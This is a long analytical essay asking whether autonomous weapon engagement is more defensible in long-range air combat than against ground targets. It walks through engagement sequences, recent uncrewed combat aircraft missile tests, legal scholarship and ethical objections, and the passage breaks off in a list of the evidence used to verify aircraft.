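# Whether autonomous engagement is more defensible in air-to-air combat than against ground targets

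## How attacks are decided in the air and on the ground, and what can be delegated

An autonomous weapon can, once someone has activated it, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments, lawyers, officers and ethicists have argued for more than a decade over whether armed forces should use such weapons, and if so where. Some argue that letting a machine choose and attack targets is more acceptable in long-range air combat than on the ground, because few civilians fly through contested airspace and fighter aircraft are plainly military. Someone could accept this comparison and still think that no machine should make the choice in either setting.

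Comparing air and ground attacks requires some knowledge of what happens before an aircraft fires a missile, who makes each decision, and where a machine could take over from a person. "Long-range" here means beyond visual range (BVR), at distances of tens of kilometres or more, where the crew knows the target only through sensors and other people's reports.

### One engagement beyond visual range

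Suppose two fighters are patrolling near a front line. A larger aircraft with a powerful radar, such as Australia's E-7A Wedgetail, flies some way behind them. Controllers on board watch a wide stretch of sky and talk to the fighters.

Detection comes first. A radar sends out pulses and picks up an echo from an object 120 kilometres away. Its computer works out the object's distance, direction and height from the echo, and its closing speed from the shift in frequency. The crew sees a mark on a display, which doesn't show the object's shape, colour or markings.

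A single radar echo is not enough to shoot at, so software joins successive echoes into a record of one moving object, with a course, a speed and a number. Air forces call this record a track. Aircraft share it over a data link so that everyone uses the same number for the same object. For the rest of the engagement, people and machines identify, assign and fire at tracks. If the software has joined echoes from two different aircraft, everyone who uses the track works from the same mistake.

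Crews and controllers label an aircraft as friend, neutral, hostile or, quite often, unknown. They base this on whether it answers a coded radio question, the characteristics of its signals and radar echoes, where it came from and how it is flying.

Someone then decides whether to fire, following rules of engagement that set out when members of the force may fire, at what, and on whose authority. In open war, commanders may have declared the opposing air force hostile, which is enough to permit an attack on its aircraft. On a tense peacetime patrol, the rules may require a threatening act first. The pilot, a controller in the radar aircraft or a headquarters on the ground can hold the authority to fire. The decision also depends on tactical factors, such as how many missiles remain, whether the wingman has already taken this target, and whether the shot would leave the fighter exposed.

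The launch itself is brief. The pilot designates the track, and the aircraft's computer calculates whether the missile can reach the target and sends the missile the target's position and velocity. The pilot then presses the button.

During guidance, the missile begins to act without the pilot. The AIM-120, or AMRAAM, is the American medium-range missile in most of the tests described below. It uses inertial sensors to steer toward the point where it should meet the target, while the launching aircraft sends corrections as the target turns. In the last part of the flight, it switches on a small radar in its nose and homes in by itself. If the pilot stops sending corrections, the missile still flies to the last predicted point and searches for the target there. Human control over the shot therefore decreases during the flight, which lasts on the order of a minute at these distances.

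The last step is assessing whether the attack worked, and this assessment is often poor. When an aircraft is wrecked, its radar track slows, drops or vanishes, but an undamaged aircraft that has dived toward the ground to escape can look the same for a while. The crew may fire again to be sure.

### Two strikes on the ground

An analyst may find an ammunition depot well behind the front on satellite pictures weeks before anyone attacks it. The building doesn't move, so it hardly needs tracking. Identifying it is slower than labelling a track and a different kind of task, because the outline of a warehouse reveals little about its use. Analysts have to establish from traffic, radio intercepts or informants that the enemy is still storing shells there. Planners then estimate who lives and works nearby and choose a weapon, fuse setting, angle of approach and time of night to limit the harm to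 them. A legal adviser reviews the file, and a commander approves it. The more civilian harm the planners expect, the more senior that commander usually has to be. US doctrine calls this process deliberate targeting.

By the time a crew takes off with the target's coordinates, most of the work of identifying the target and deciding to attack it is done. A satellite-guided bomb steers to those coordinates and would hit them just as accurately if families had moved into the building the day before. In the final hour, the main task left to human judgement is noticing such a change and calling off the attack. The attack is later assessed from pictures, which may show a hole in the roof but not what was under it.

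Air-to-air attacks differ from the depot attack mostly in timing and in what the weapon follows. Fighter crews have to find, identify and judge their target within one flight, and their missile follows that target as it moves. The people attacking the depot judged the site days earlier, and their bomb goes to that fixed location.

Attacking a ground target that appears during a mission is closer to air-to-air combat. Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher pulls out of a shed while a drone is overhead, and the drone's crew spots it on camera. The steps run in much the same order as in the air (the American list is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but they involve rather different work. Tracking means keeping the camera on the truck through traffic and under trees, and the truck that comes out from under a bridge may not be the one that went under it. Identification relies on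 a picture, which several people can look at and argue over. The picture often shows more than a radar echo would, such as launch tubes, a tarpaulin or men loading.

But the crew also has to watch the surroundings, including the street, the houses and anyone walking into the frame, and check them again just before release. A commander, or a controller with the troops nearby, weighs what the crew reports against the value of destroying the launcher. People can also guide the weapon for longer than in air-to-air combat. With a laser-guided missile, the crew keeps a laser pointed at the truck, and if a child runs up, they can move it to an empty field until the last few seconds before impact. The same camera stays on the scene after the strike.

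Fighter crews beyond visual range have no such picture of their target, but there is also far less around it that they need to look at. Much of the disagreement about how the domains compare is over which of these facts should count for more.

### What a machine can take over

In all of these attacks, radars already detect objects and software builds tracks without a person approving each step, and hardly anyone objects. People disagree about delegating selection (the choice of which particular thing to attack) and weapon release. "Autonomy" in this field can refer to any of three arrangements, and people switch between these meanings.

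Homing is the oldest form of delegation. A person chooses the target and the weapon steers itself there, as the AIM-120 does in its last seconds of flight and as heat-seeking missiles have done since the 1950s. The seeker still does a little of the selection, because it has to lock onto one of the echoes or heat sources in front of it, and in a crowded sky it may lock onto the wrong one. But a person picked a particular aircraft and can answer for that choice. This depends on how the crew uses the missile as much as on how engineers built it. If a pilot fired an AIM-120 without a track, it would switch on its radar and home in on the first suitable echo it detected, which would be a target nobody had chosen.

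US officers describe plans for another arrangement, in which the machine proposes a target and a person approves it. Aerospace America reported a 2026 conference panel at which Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on uncrewed aircraft at the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that autonomy can help identify threats and recommend engagements while operators validate that the target is hostile and authorise release. He took this to be what Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who runs tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, described testing the same arrangement. His team flies XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for later aircraft. It began with basic navigation and safety checks, moved on to one-against-one beyond-visual-range intercepts, and most recently flew a two-against-two scenario in which an F-15E and an F-16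 worked with two autonomously controlled XQ-58s. Some of the programs controlling the intercepts followed hand-written rules, and others had learned by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over many simulated fights. All of them needed permission before taking a simulated shot.

In the remaining arrangement, delegated engagement, a machine, not a person, selects the particular target and fires, within limits that people set beforehand. The limits might be a box of airspace, a period of two hours, a class of aircraft and a maximum number of missiles. Such weapons have long existed in narrow roles. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, on its automatic setting, detects and shoots at missiles closing on a ship. Israel's Harpy flies to an area, searches for radar transmitters and dives on one. The designers restricted each weapon to a small class of targets with an unusual signature, which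 is a very fast object coming straight at the ship for Phalanx and a certain type of radar for Harpy.

The main dispute is over delegated engagement, and the claim that air combat is the easier case refers to this kind of delegation. Few people now object to homing. People do argue about human approval, chiefly over whether someone with a few seconds and a screen of recommendations is really judging anything, but most critics want to improve the approval process rather than abolish it.

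As a rough test, an attack counts as delegated engagement if the person authorising it cannot, at that moment, point to what the weapon will hit. A pilot who designates a track can point to the target, even though the missile steers itself, and so can an operator who approves a recommendation. An officer who switches on an armed patrol over a box of airspace cannot, because the target may not have taken off yet. The amount of flying the software does is irrelevant to this test, since an aircraft may take off, navigate, manoeuvre and land on its own while a person still chooses every target.

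### Practice in late 2026

The question has gained some urgency because air forces plan to fly uncrewed jets, which the US calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force has ordered two types into production, Anduril's FQ-44A and General Atomics' FQ-42A (test aircraft have a Y prefix). *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) puts the intended purchase at 500 or more by 2032. Air combat is to be their main job at first. An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*, that weapons work on both types was centred on versions of the AIM-120. So if the United States ever delegated engagement to these aircraft, the issue would probably arise in air combat before it arose against ground targets.

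Between late 2025 and the end of November 2026, uncrewed jets of this class fired air-to-air missiles in four publicly known sets of tests. Some accounts of who authorised the shots are much better than others.

The Turkish test came before the Australian one. A Kizilelma, an uncrewed aircraft from the Turkish firm Baykar, detected and tracked a jet-powered target drone and shot it down with a Gokdogan missile, guided by the aircraft's own radar. *Not today, but soon* (2026), a commentary in The Strategist that compares the two tests, dates the shot to 30 November 2025, while Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026) puts it in December. The Kizilelma carried out several steps of the engagement sequence on board, but nobody has published who gave permission to fire. *Not today, but soon* infers that a crew member in one of the accompanying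 F-16s most likely did, because a first test calls for caution. The inference is sensible, but the test does not prove that a person released the weapon, and it provides no evidence that the Kizilelma chose to fire.

The Australian test, in December 2025, has a much clearer record. According to Boeing, as reported in The Strategist, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail took charge of an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat. The crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet detected, identified and tracked the target drone and sent the data to the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into position and, when the operator on the Wedgetail gave permission, fired an AIM-120, which hit. People on two different aircraft therefore identified the target and decided to fire, while the Ghost Bat positioned itself and launched the missile, which guided itself in the last part of its flight.

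Anduril's YFQ-44A fired next, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, at a simulated target that the Air Force called a "digital target". *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026) reported that the missile was inert. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile was tracking its target after it left the aircraft (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, said in a statement to the same outlet that the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The operator was evidently some distance away, since Shushnar called it a "beyond-line-of-sight strike".

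Here a person chooses a particular track and a machine carries out the attack, an arrangement the U.S. Air Force has presented as a matter of principle. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the service's announcement, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft throughout, can decide to release a weapon. As of December 2026, this is the plainest official statement on the point from any country flying such jets.

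In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the service's critical major weapons programmes, said the tests show that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Whether this amounts to delegated engagement depends on what a pilot may put into the parameters. If the pilot names a track, and the aircraft works out its own approach and moment of launch, then a person has still selected the target. Shushnar's account of the July shot fits that reading. If the pilot may instead name an area of airspace and a class of aircraft, the machine selects the target. The promise that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously rules this out under present policy, but White's description would still cover it if the policy changed.

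General Atomics' YFQ-42A made its first shot in November 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reported on 1 December that it had launched an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Navy's China Lake range in California. Rogoway quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Rogoway does not report who authorised this launch. An operator presumably did, because the July statement covers the whole programme, but the evidence for operator authorisation is weaker here than for the YFQ-44A's shot.

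The tests show that uncrewed jets can launch a missile on command and support it in flight. That is an achievement, but it covers a fairly small part of the engagement sequence. None of the tests examined whether a machine can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The organisers had arranged the target in advance, and in the two American shots the target existed only as data.

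Software has taken over more of the flying and the tactics. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, distinguishes flight autonomy, which handles take-off, landing and keeping to a route, from mission autonomy, which turns a pilot's basic direction into complex action. In a February 2026 test, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A drone for more than four hours, interpreting commands from a person on the ground. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A from his cockpit. According to the Air Force, he issued "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software carried out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

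A few weeks later, on 26 October 2026, two FQ-44As flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range and performed coordinated beyond-visual-range manoeuvres under Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) attributes the same date to Shield AI, and the news came out on 9 November. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the manoeuvres as counter-air tactics (tactics for fighting other aircraft). The flight is good evidence that software can handle the geometry of a long-range fight with more than one aircraft, but it has no bearing on who would authorise a shot.

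Even so, these flights narrow the practical gap between human approval and delegated engagement. Borger said that CCAs respond to commands about intent, so one operator can manage several at once and leave the procedural work to the machines. McMullen's test programs already work out when to shoot and then request approval. For delegated engagement, they would only need to fire without waiting for that approval. The approval step is a software rule that people could remove without building a new aircraft.

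Countries and companies already differ on whether uncrewed combat aircraft will need human permission to shoot. The commentary in The Strategist predicts that European air forces will require it, at least for now. It also notes that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, has acknowledged that human supervision would be hard to sustain against opponents with fully autonomous combat aircraft. Baykar, however, says that its Kizilelmas will eventually patrol and intercept autonomously within designated airspace, including launching missiles. The commentary suggests this may mean zones in which anything in the air is an allowable target.

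## The argument for delegating more in air combat

Baykar expects its jets to intercept aircraft by themselves one day, at least inside designated airspace. The reasons for thinking this might be acceptable come mostly from lawyers and air force officers, who were usually arguing about something else, such as whether to ban autonomous weapons altogether. They tend to offer one or two reasons at a time. Putting their texts together gives an argument with five premises:

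1. Few civilians are present where fighters fight.
2. The targets are military by nature, so their status does not depend on what anyone is doing with them.
3. Pilots firing beyond visual range already rely on sensors to identify the target, so delegation gives up less human perception than it would elsewhere.
4. Speed favours machines, because an air battle can move faster than a person can react.
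5. The target is a machine rather than a person.

Someone could conclude from these arguments that delegated engagement is more defensible in the air than on the ground, or that it is defensible in the air. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, just as driving home drunk is still wrong on an empty road even though it is worse on a busy one.

### Civilians and plainly military targets

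Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the clearest version of the premise that air combat endangers few civilians. All three are lawyers who oppose a ban, and Reisner once headed the Israeli military's international law department. They note that the most automated weapons already in service, such as Phalanx and the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences, generally work in settings "such as the air or sea" where the risk to civilians is very small. They also imagine autonomous aircraft fighting one another over the open ocean, and argue that distinguishing civilians from combatants would hardly be an issue because no civilians would be present.

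Some who argue for delegating more in air combat make the same case for tank battles in uninhabited deserts, submarine hunting and the defence of ships against missiles. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could be lawful in a place without civilians. Its examples are an attack on tanks in a remote desert and one on warships far from shipping routes, and neither involves air combat. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) had already used both examples in replying to Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban.

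So these writers are contrasting empty places with crowded ones, and some of the empty places are in the sky. That still supports the view that autonomous engagement is more defensible in the air than against ground targets, provided that the airspace where fighters meet usually holds fewer civilians than the ground where armies meet. There would be exceptions, since a fight beside a busy air route could endanger more civilians than a tank battle in the desert. Schmitt and Thurnher add that such a weapon would have to stay inside a set area, and arguably a set period, because few places are always empty. An airspace with few civil aircraft may still hold a lot of people, since one airliner can carry several hundred.

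Where air combat poses no danger to bystanders, the most common objection to autonomous weapons does not apply. That alone does not show that autonomous engagement there is defensible outright, because it leaves open whether a machine may choose to kill the enemy crew.

The premise about military targets rests on a treaty definition that Schmitt and Thurnher quote. An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A fighter qualifies by nature, so during a war it is a lawful target whether it is attacking, patrolling or flying home with no missiles left. A warehouse usually qualifies only through its use, which somebody has to discover and then keep checking. The Red Cross draws on the same distinction in its proposals for limiting autonomous weapons. The distinction makes a fighter an easier case than a warehouse, and a much easier one than a man in civilian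 clothes who may be an insurgent. It doesn't make a fighter an easier case than a tank, which is also military by nature.

The premise that a fighter is a lawful target is also limited, because the attacker must first know that the aircraft is a fighter. An aircraft that is plainly military up close can still be an ambiguous mark on a radar display. Schmitt and Thurnher touch on this when they write that, if civil aircraft might be present, it would be unlawful to send out a weapon that has sensors for telling military from civil aircraft with those sensors switched off, but they assume that the sensors would work.

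In *Automating the right stuff*, a law article about what he calls the robot pilot, DeSon (2014) treats air and ground engagements separately. He discusses airliners and beyond-visual-range shots as problems of identification, while his discussion of proportionality, the rule against causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, starts with a Predator drone pilot. That division seems about right, because the hard problem in a ground strike is often judging who else will die, and in air combat it is more often identifying the object on the display.

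### Sensors and speed

*Losing Humanity* objected that a machine lacks the human qualities needed to judge a person's intentions. Schmitt replied that people already routinely attack beyond visual range without any such perception of the enemy, and that nobody seriously calls the weapons unlawful in themselves. Byrnes (2014), a US Air Force captain, argued in *Nightfall* that machines would come to outfight human pilots, and called the widespread use of guided missiles "an implicit admission of reliance on automation". Deptula (2023), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, once commanded the force policing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he lists the AIM-120 and its Russian and Chinese counterparts as evidence that autonomy in war is already widespread.

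The missiles are weak evidence for delegated engagement, because they normally home in on an aircraft that a person has chosen. Schmitt's point is stronger, but it concerns what the pilot perceives and doesn't address the loss of the pilot's decision. A pilot who never sees the target may still add something to that decision. Faced with an unidentified track, the pilot may know that an airliner is running late, that a friendly aircraft has lost its radio, or that the controller sounded unsure a minute ago. Engineers could perhaps give a machine some of this information.

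The premise works well as a comparison with a drone crew watching a truck on camera, who can base their decision on a detailed view of the scene, but badly with artillery crews, who routinely fire at coordinates without seeing the target. Someone could also argue from the same premise that having a person there to doubt the sensors matters more when they provide so little information.

Schmitt responds that people also doubt sensors that are right. He cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 believing it was descending towards them, while their computers correctly showed it climbing. If machines would make fewer such mistakes overall, that would count towards the absolute conclusion, but it would also count in favour of delegating against ground targets.

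Nearly all of these texts mention speed. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that future combat may move too fast for human operators, and that a force without fully autonomous weapons would always be reacting to an enemy that has them. Byrnes estimates that a machine could make millions of corrections to its manoeuvre in the 200 to 300 milliseconds a person takes to react to a simple stimulus.

Byrnes's imaginary aircraft, the FQ-X, shows its advantage by closing to gun range and outmanoeuvring a crewed fighter. Quarter-seconds matter a great deal in that kind of fight, but much less when a missile will take a minute to arrive. A later flight test also took place at close range. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, software flew an X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. The test is good evidence for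 Byrnes's view of machine flying, but it has little bearing on whether a person has time to approve a long-range shot.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that once aircraft fly so fast that only software can fly them, their weapons may also have to be automated to work with the rest of the aircraft. They may be right, but uncrewed jets can also give people more time to decide. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) describes aircraft such as Anduril's Fury as a way to draw fire and extend sensor range, so that pilots get a few more seconds before deciding how and when to strike.

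The need for speed also arises outside air combat. Iron Dome and Patriot are ground-based, and their operators have very little time to respond to an incoming rocket or missile. Anderson and colleagues also point to Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit vehicles moving among civilians in a city. They argue that a shorter gap between identifying a target and hitting it leaves less time for civilians to move into the line of fire. Speed therefore gives some support to delegation in both domains and does little to distinguish between them.

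It also differs in kind from the other reasons, because it explains why commanders will want to delegate and what they might lose by refusing. Deptula bases a moral argument on that risk. He argues that the faster side can end the war sooner, with fewer dead on both sides, and that a country that gives up these weapons risks losing to states with very different values. He also expects automatic target recognition to reduce misidentification, though he gives no measured error rates. If he is right, the absolute conclusion is much stronger. But Deptula is defending autonomous weapons in general and doesn't single out air combat. One of his examples involves ground targets in northern Iraq, where he ordered attacks with inert bombs on air defences that the Iraqi military had placed near protected sites. He thinks autonomy would improve that sort of precision.

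### Whether the target is a machine

Anderson and colleagues write that existing autonomous weapons are generally for defence "against other machines". That is true of Phalanx shooting at a missile, but a crewed fighter has one or two people in it, and a large radar aircraft has many more. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that a ban on "lethal decision making" by machines would leave it unclear what to do about a tank, ship or aircraft with a combatant inside.

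Firing at a crewed aircraft is likely to kill the crew, even if the pilot who fires is aiming at the aircraft and would be content to see them eject. That intention may matter to how the pilot feels about it, but a gunner who fires at a tank could offer the same defence. The premise is therefore false for crewed aircraft in the sense that matters. It is true for uncrewed aircraft, and there it supports the absolute conclusion more directly than anything else on the list, because nobody is aboard for the machine to kill.

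Byrnes bases one of his proposals on this difference. A machine could fire freely on enemy uncrewed aircraft but would need an operator's consent before killing a person. His other proposal divides an engagement into five phases (searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill) and sets the degree of autonomy separately for each. The aircraft could then hunt with its data link silent, which makes it harder to detect, and contact its operator when the moral questions outweigh the tactical risk. Byrnes strongly advocates using machines in air combat, but he does not argue that they should decide by themselves to kill pilots.

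The US Navy was cautious about strike missions in the same period. Majumdar (2014), in *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, reported that the Navy's planned carrier drone would be autonomous but have a "man-on-the-loop", a person who supervises and can step in.

### France and Germany on their joint fighter

When France and Germany set out to develop the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter with accompanying drones, officials had to say how much they would let such aircraft decide. Aviation Today's *Flexible neural networks needed FCAS Airbus official says* (2020) quotes Brigadier General Gerald Funke, then the project's leader at the German defence ministry. He wrote that Germany would not accept any technical concept that let a system authorise someone's death "solely on the basis of the logic of an algorithm". In the same article, the analyst Ulrike Franke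 described France as apparently more open to military AI and autonomous weapons.

Funke's sentence applies as much to a fighter pilot as to an infantryman. In an Airbus press release about the programme's expert panel, one of those involved went further and spoke of ensuring full human control "at all times and under all circumstances". But *Future Combat Air System*, a text from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, accepts that using automated defences can be responsible when humans can't react quickly enough, so long as people decide to use the system and configure it properly. This version of the premise about speed fits defence against an incoming missile better than an attack on another fighter.

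The two governments' formal position leaves more room for delegation than Funke's words suggest. FCAS Forum's *Protocol*, the minutes of a discussion forum on the programme, describes a paper that the governments submitted to United Nations talks in June 2021. In it, they asked states to renounce lethal weapons operating "completely outside a human chain of command and control". An officer who sends an armed drone to patrol a box of airspace for two hours is part of a chain of command, so the proposal would arguably not cover the drone even if it picked its own targets.

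In April 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee had likewise advised giving up fully autonomous lethal weapons and attaching conditions to partially autonomous ones. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat* quotes the committee's definition of partially autonomous weapons as systems to which commanders agree to delegate some of the calculations behind decisions, within a general framework set by people. That could include delegated engagement, depending on how one reads "calculations".

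French air force writing is more conservative. Hurault and Blättler, at the research centre of the French air force academy, describe AI as speeding up the collection of information while leaving the decision to shoot or hold fire with people. They studied how to train crews for that decision, with 70 crew members from fighter squadrons. According to Air Actualités, the air force's magazine, AI beats people at particular tasks but struggles to put actions in context. If so, machines are weakest at what a pilot adds to the radar picture. None of these French and German statements treats air combat as an exception.

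### Killing without a human decision

Some people would object to delegated engagement even if no civilians were nearby and the machine never misidentified anything. They hold that a human being should not die because a machine selected them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even enemies in war stand in some relation to each other as people, and that handing the killing to a machine may fail to respect the humanity of the person it kills. Combatants can have this complaint as well as civilians, since being a lawful target does not take away someone's dignity.

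The usual reply is that war has long been impersonal. A gunner shelling a map square doesn't think about the particular people in it, and a pilot firing at a track 60 kilometres away knows nothing about the person in the other cockpit. Defenders of the objection can answer that the pilot still decided that this aircraft, with somebody in it, should be destroyed. The dispute depends largely on how much that rather thin decision matters, and reasonable people disagree.

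It also depends on what kind of thing the machine is. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When robots rule the waves*, argue that war at sea has its own ethical character, and that it matters whether we think of an armed robot boat as a vessel or a weapon. The same question arises for an uncrewed jet. If the jet is like a long-range missile, the officer who sent it did the killing, and the relation between two people survives, though only just. If it is more like a pilot, a machine has replaced one of those people.

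This objection applies equally to a crewed fighter and a crewed tank, but a related worry differs between air and ground. *Losing Humanity* argued that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. Schmitt replied that emotions have also driven people to massacre. Whoever is right, a soldier who can see a frightened face at a checkpoint has more opportunity to feel compassion than a pilot looking at a radar display, so less compassion is lost by delegating in long-range air combat.

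### Whether a permitted exception would spread

Human Rights Watch and other supporters of a ban worry that weapons allowed in easy settings would end up in hard ones. To object for this reason is largely to accept that air combat is the easier case, and to consider allowing delegation there dangerous because it is easier. The objection applies equally to ground targets in easy settings, such as tanks in the desert.

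Anderson and colleagues concede that gradual improvements will probably push autonomous weapons into more varied environments, including ones with civilians present. They also think that engineers could probably reprogram a nearly autonomous weapon to remove the human role, and that an outside observer would struggle to tell the difference. They oppose a ban because this would make it easy to evade. They would rather have lawyers review each weapon for the setting where a force intends to use it, and have states gradually agree on common standards.

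In the mid-2000s the US Army mounted the Phalanx, a ship's gun, on trailers in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. It used rounds that destroy themselves in flight, because ordinary ones would have fallen on people. Both sides can cite this example, since the weapon did spread from sea to land, but the army changed it to suit the new setting.

An uncrewed fighter that carries AIM-120s for air combat this year could carry bombs for ground attack later, with much the same mission software. Target identification would not transfer so easily, because software trained to classify radar tracks has not been trained to recognize trucks and sheds. A commander under pressure might be tempted to use it against ground targets anyway, which gives the objection some force.

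DeSon fears a spread in the opposite direction, toward stricter standards. He argues that drone strikes have already led people to expect more precision than the law requires. Robot pilots could raise the standard again, until people tolerate no civilian harm in either domain, and human pilots might then be unable to meet it. Anyone mainly concerned about civilians would welcome this result.

### Who answers for a mistake

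In 2007, Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death.

Byrnes finds the responsibility problem real but limited. When the aircraft does what its operator intended, responsibility runs up the chain of command as usual. When it kills people unintentionally, blame is harder to assign. He compares this with 1994, when US fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. Nobody went to prison. Responsibility can evidently be hard to assign in crewed air combat too, but that is little reassurance, and Byrnes himself treats the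 case as a warning to settle responsibility in advance. Anderson and colleagues hold the commander responsible for an operation, including the choice of weapons.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a more radical answer in 2016. They think the right question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not the one Sparrow asks, and that public authorities should regulate its design so that it does. If a regulator limits how often the weapon may fail, makers or commanders who fall short of that standard are to blame. But if they meet it and an accident still happens, there may be nobody to blame, much as when a properly built bridge fails in a freak storm.

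Sparrow's objection applies in both domains, but perhaps not equally. A planned strike on a depot leaves a record of a commander's approval, so it is fairly clear whom to question afterwards. In air combat, one aircraft may supply the track, another the identification and a third the missile, which spreads responsibility even when people make all the decisions. Simpson and Müller's answer, however, should work better in the air if few civilians are there, because most of the risk would then fall on military crews. Some of that risk would fall on friendly pilots, who accepted the danger from enemy missiles but might not accept it from their own side's.

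To set a fair limit, a regulator would need to know how often the machine picks the wrong aircraft and how often human crews do in the same conditions. Test shots at targets prearranged by the organisers cannot provide these error rates.

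## What must be verified before an attack in the air and on land

The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate, for machines or for people. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), Lieutenant Colonel Haider of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre asked "how good is good enough?" and pointed out that no technology is free of errors. The law instead imposes duties on attackers before and during each attack. These duties are similar in the air and on land, but diplomats wrote the detailed treaty rules mainly for attacks that affect people on the ground.

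Distinction is the duty to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they find that the target is not lawful. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It allows some incidental civilian deaths, even foreseen ones, in an attack on a military target.

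These duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) notes that the United States and Israel never joined it. Both countries still accept its core targeting rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must. The paper also mentions two US strikes on Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan, where the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. So verification can fail on the ground as well, even when the weapon is accurate and the target doesn't move.

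### Why the treaty covers less in the air

Article 49(3) applies the protocol's detailed rules on attacks to any warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and to all attacks from the air against targets on land. It otherwise leaves the existing law of air warfare unchanged. All of these rules therefore cover the bombing of a depot, but they normally don't cover a missile shot at an aircraft over the open ocean. They do cover a fight above a town, because wreckage and stray missiles may land on people. Read literally, they would not protect an airliner's passengers over the sea, because the passengers are not on land.

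Article 57(4) sets a shorter duty for operations at sea or in the air. Each side must take all "reasonable" precautions to avoid losses of civilian lives and damage to civilian objects. Attacks on land require all "feasible" precautions instead. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol treats "reasonable" as slightly less demanding, although it is hard to think of a shot that one standard would allow and the other forbid.

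Melzer and Boothby explain in *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a course manual for the Swiss defence department, that states have never comprehensively codified this body of law. Customary law fills most of the gap. The closest thing to a code is the HPCR Manual, which a group of experts completed in 2009 for Harvard University's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research. Its 175 rules are not binding. Markham and Schmitt call the manual "unofficial, yet authoritative", but Schmitt helped draft it.

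The Manual requires "all feasible precautions" before an attack on an aircraft in flight, the same standard that applies to attacks on land. This duty applies equally to uncrewed aircraft. A state that accepts the Manual as a fair account of customary law can't argue that the treaty's silence lets it check less carefully in air combat.

Under the Manual, only military aircraft may carry out attacks. *Harvard Manual relevant today* (2025) reproduces a comment that an autonomous drone can qualify as a military aircraft if people under the control of regular armed forces programmed it. "Programmed" probably refers to setting up the aircraft for its mission rather than writing its software. Companies write much of the software for collaborative combat aircraft, so otherwise an air force jet could lose its legal status because a contractor wrote its code.

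### The evidence to weigh before firing at an aircraft

According to the Manual, attackers ought to verify an aircraft by the best means available in the circumstances, taking account of how immediate any threat is. The experts listed evidence that may be relevant:

- what someone can see of the aircraft
- its replies to spoken radio warnings
- its heat signature
- its radar signature
- its electronic emissions
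- its identification modes and codes
- how many aircraft there are, and in what formation
- its height, speed, course and other flight characteristics
- information from air traffic control, before and during the flight, about which aircraft might be there

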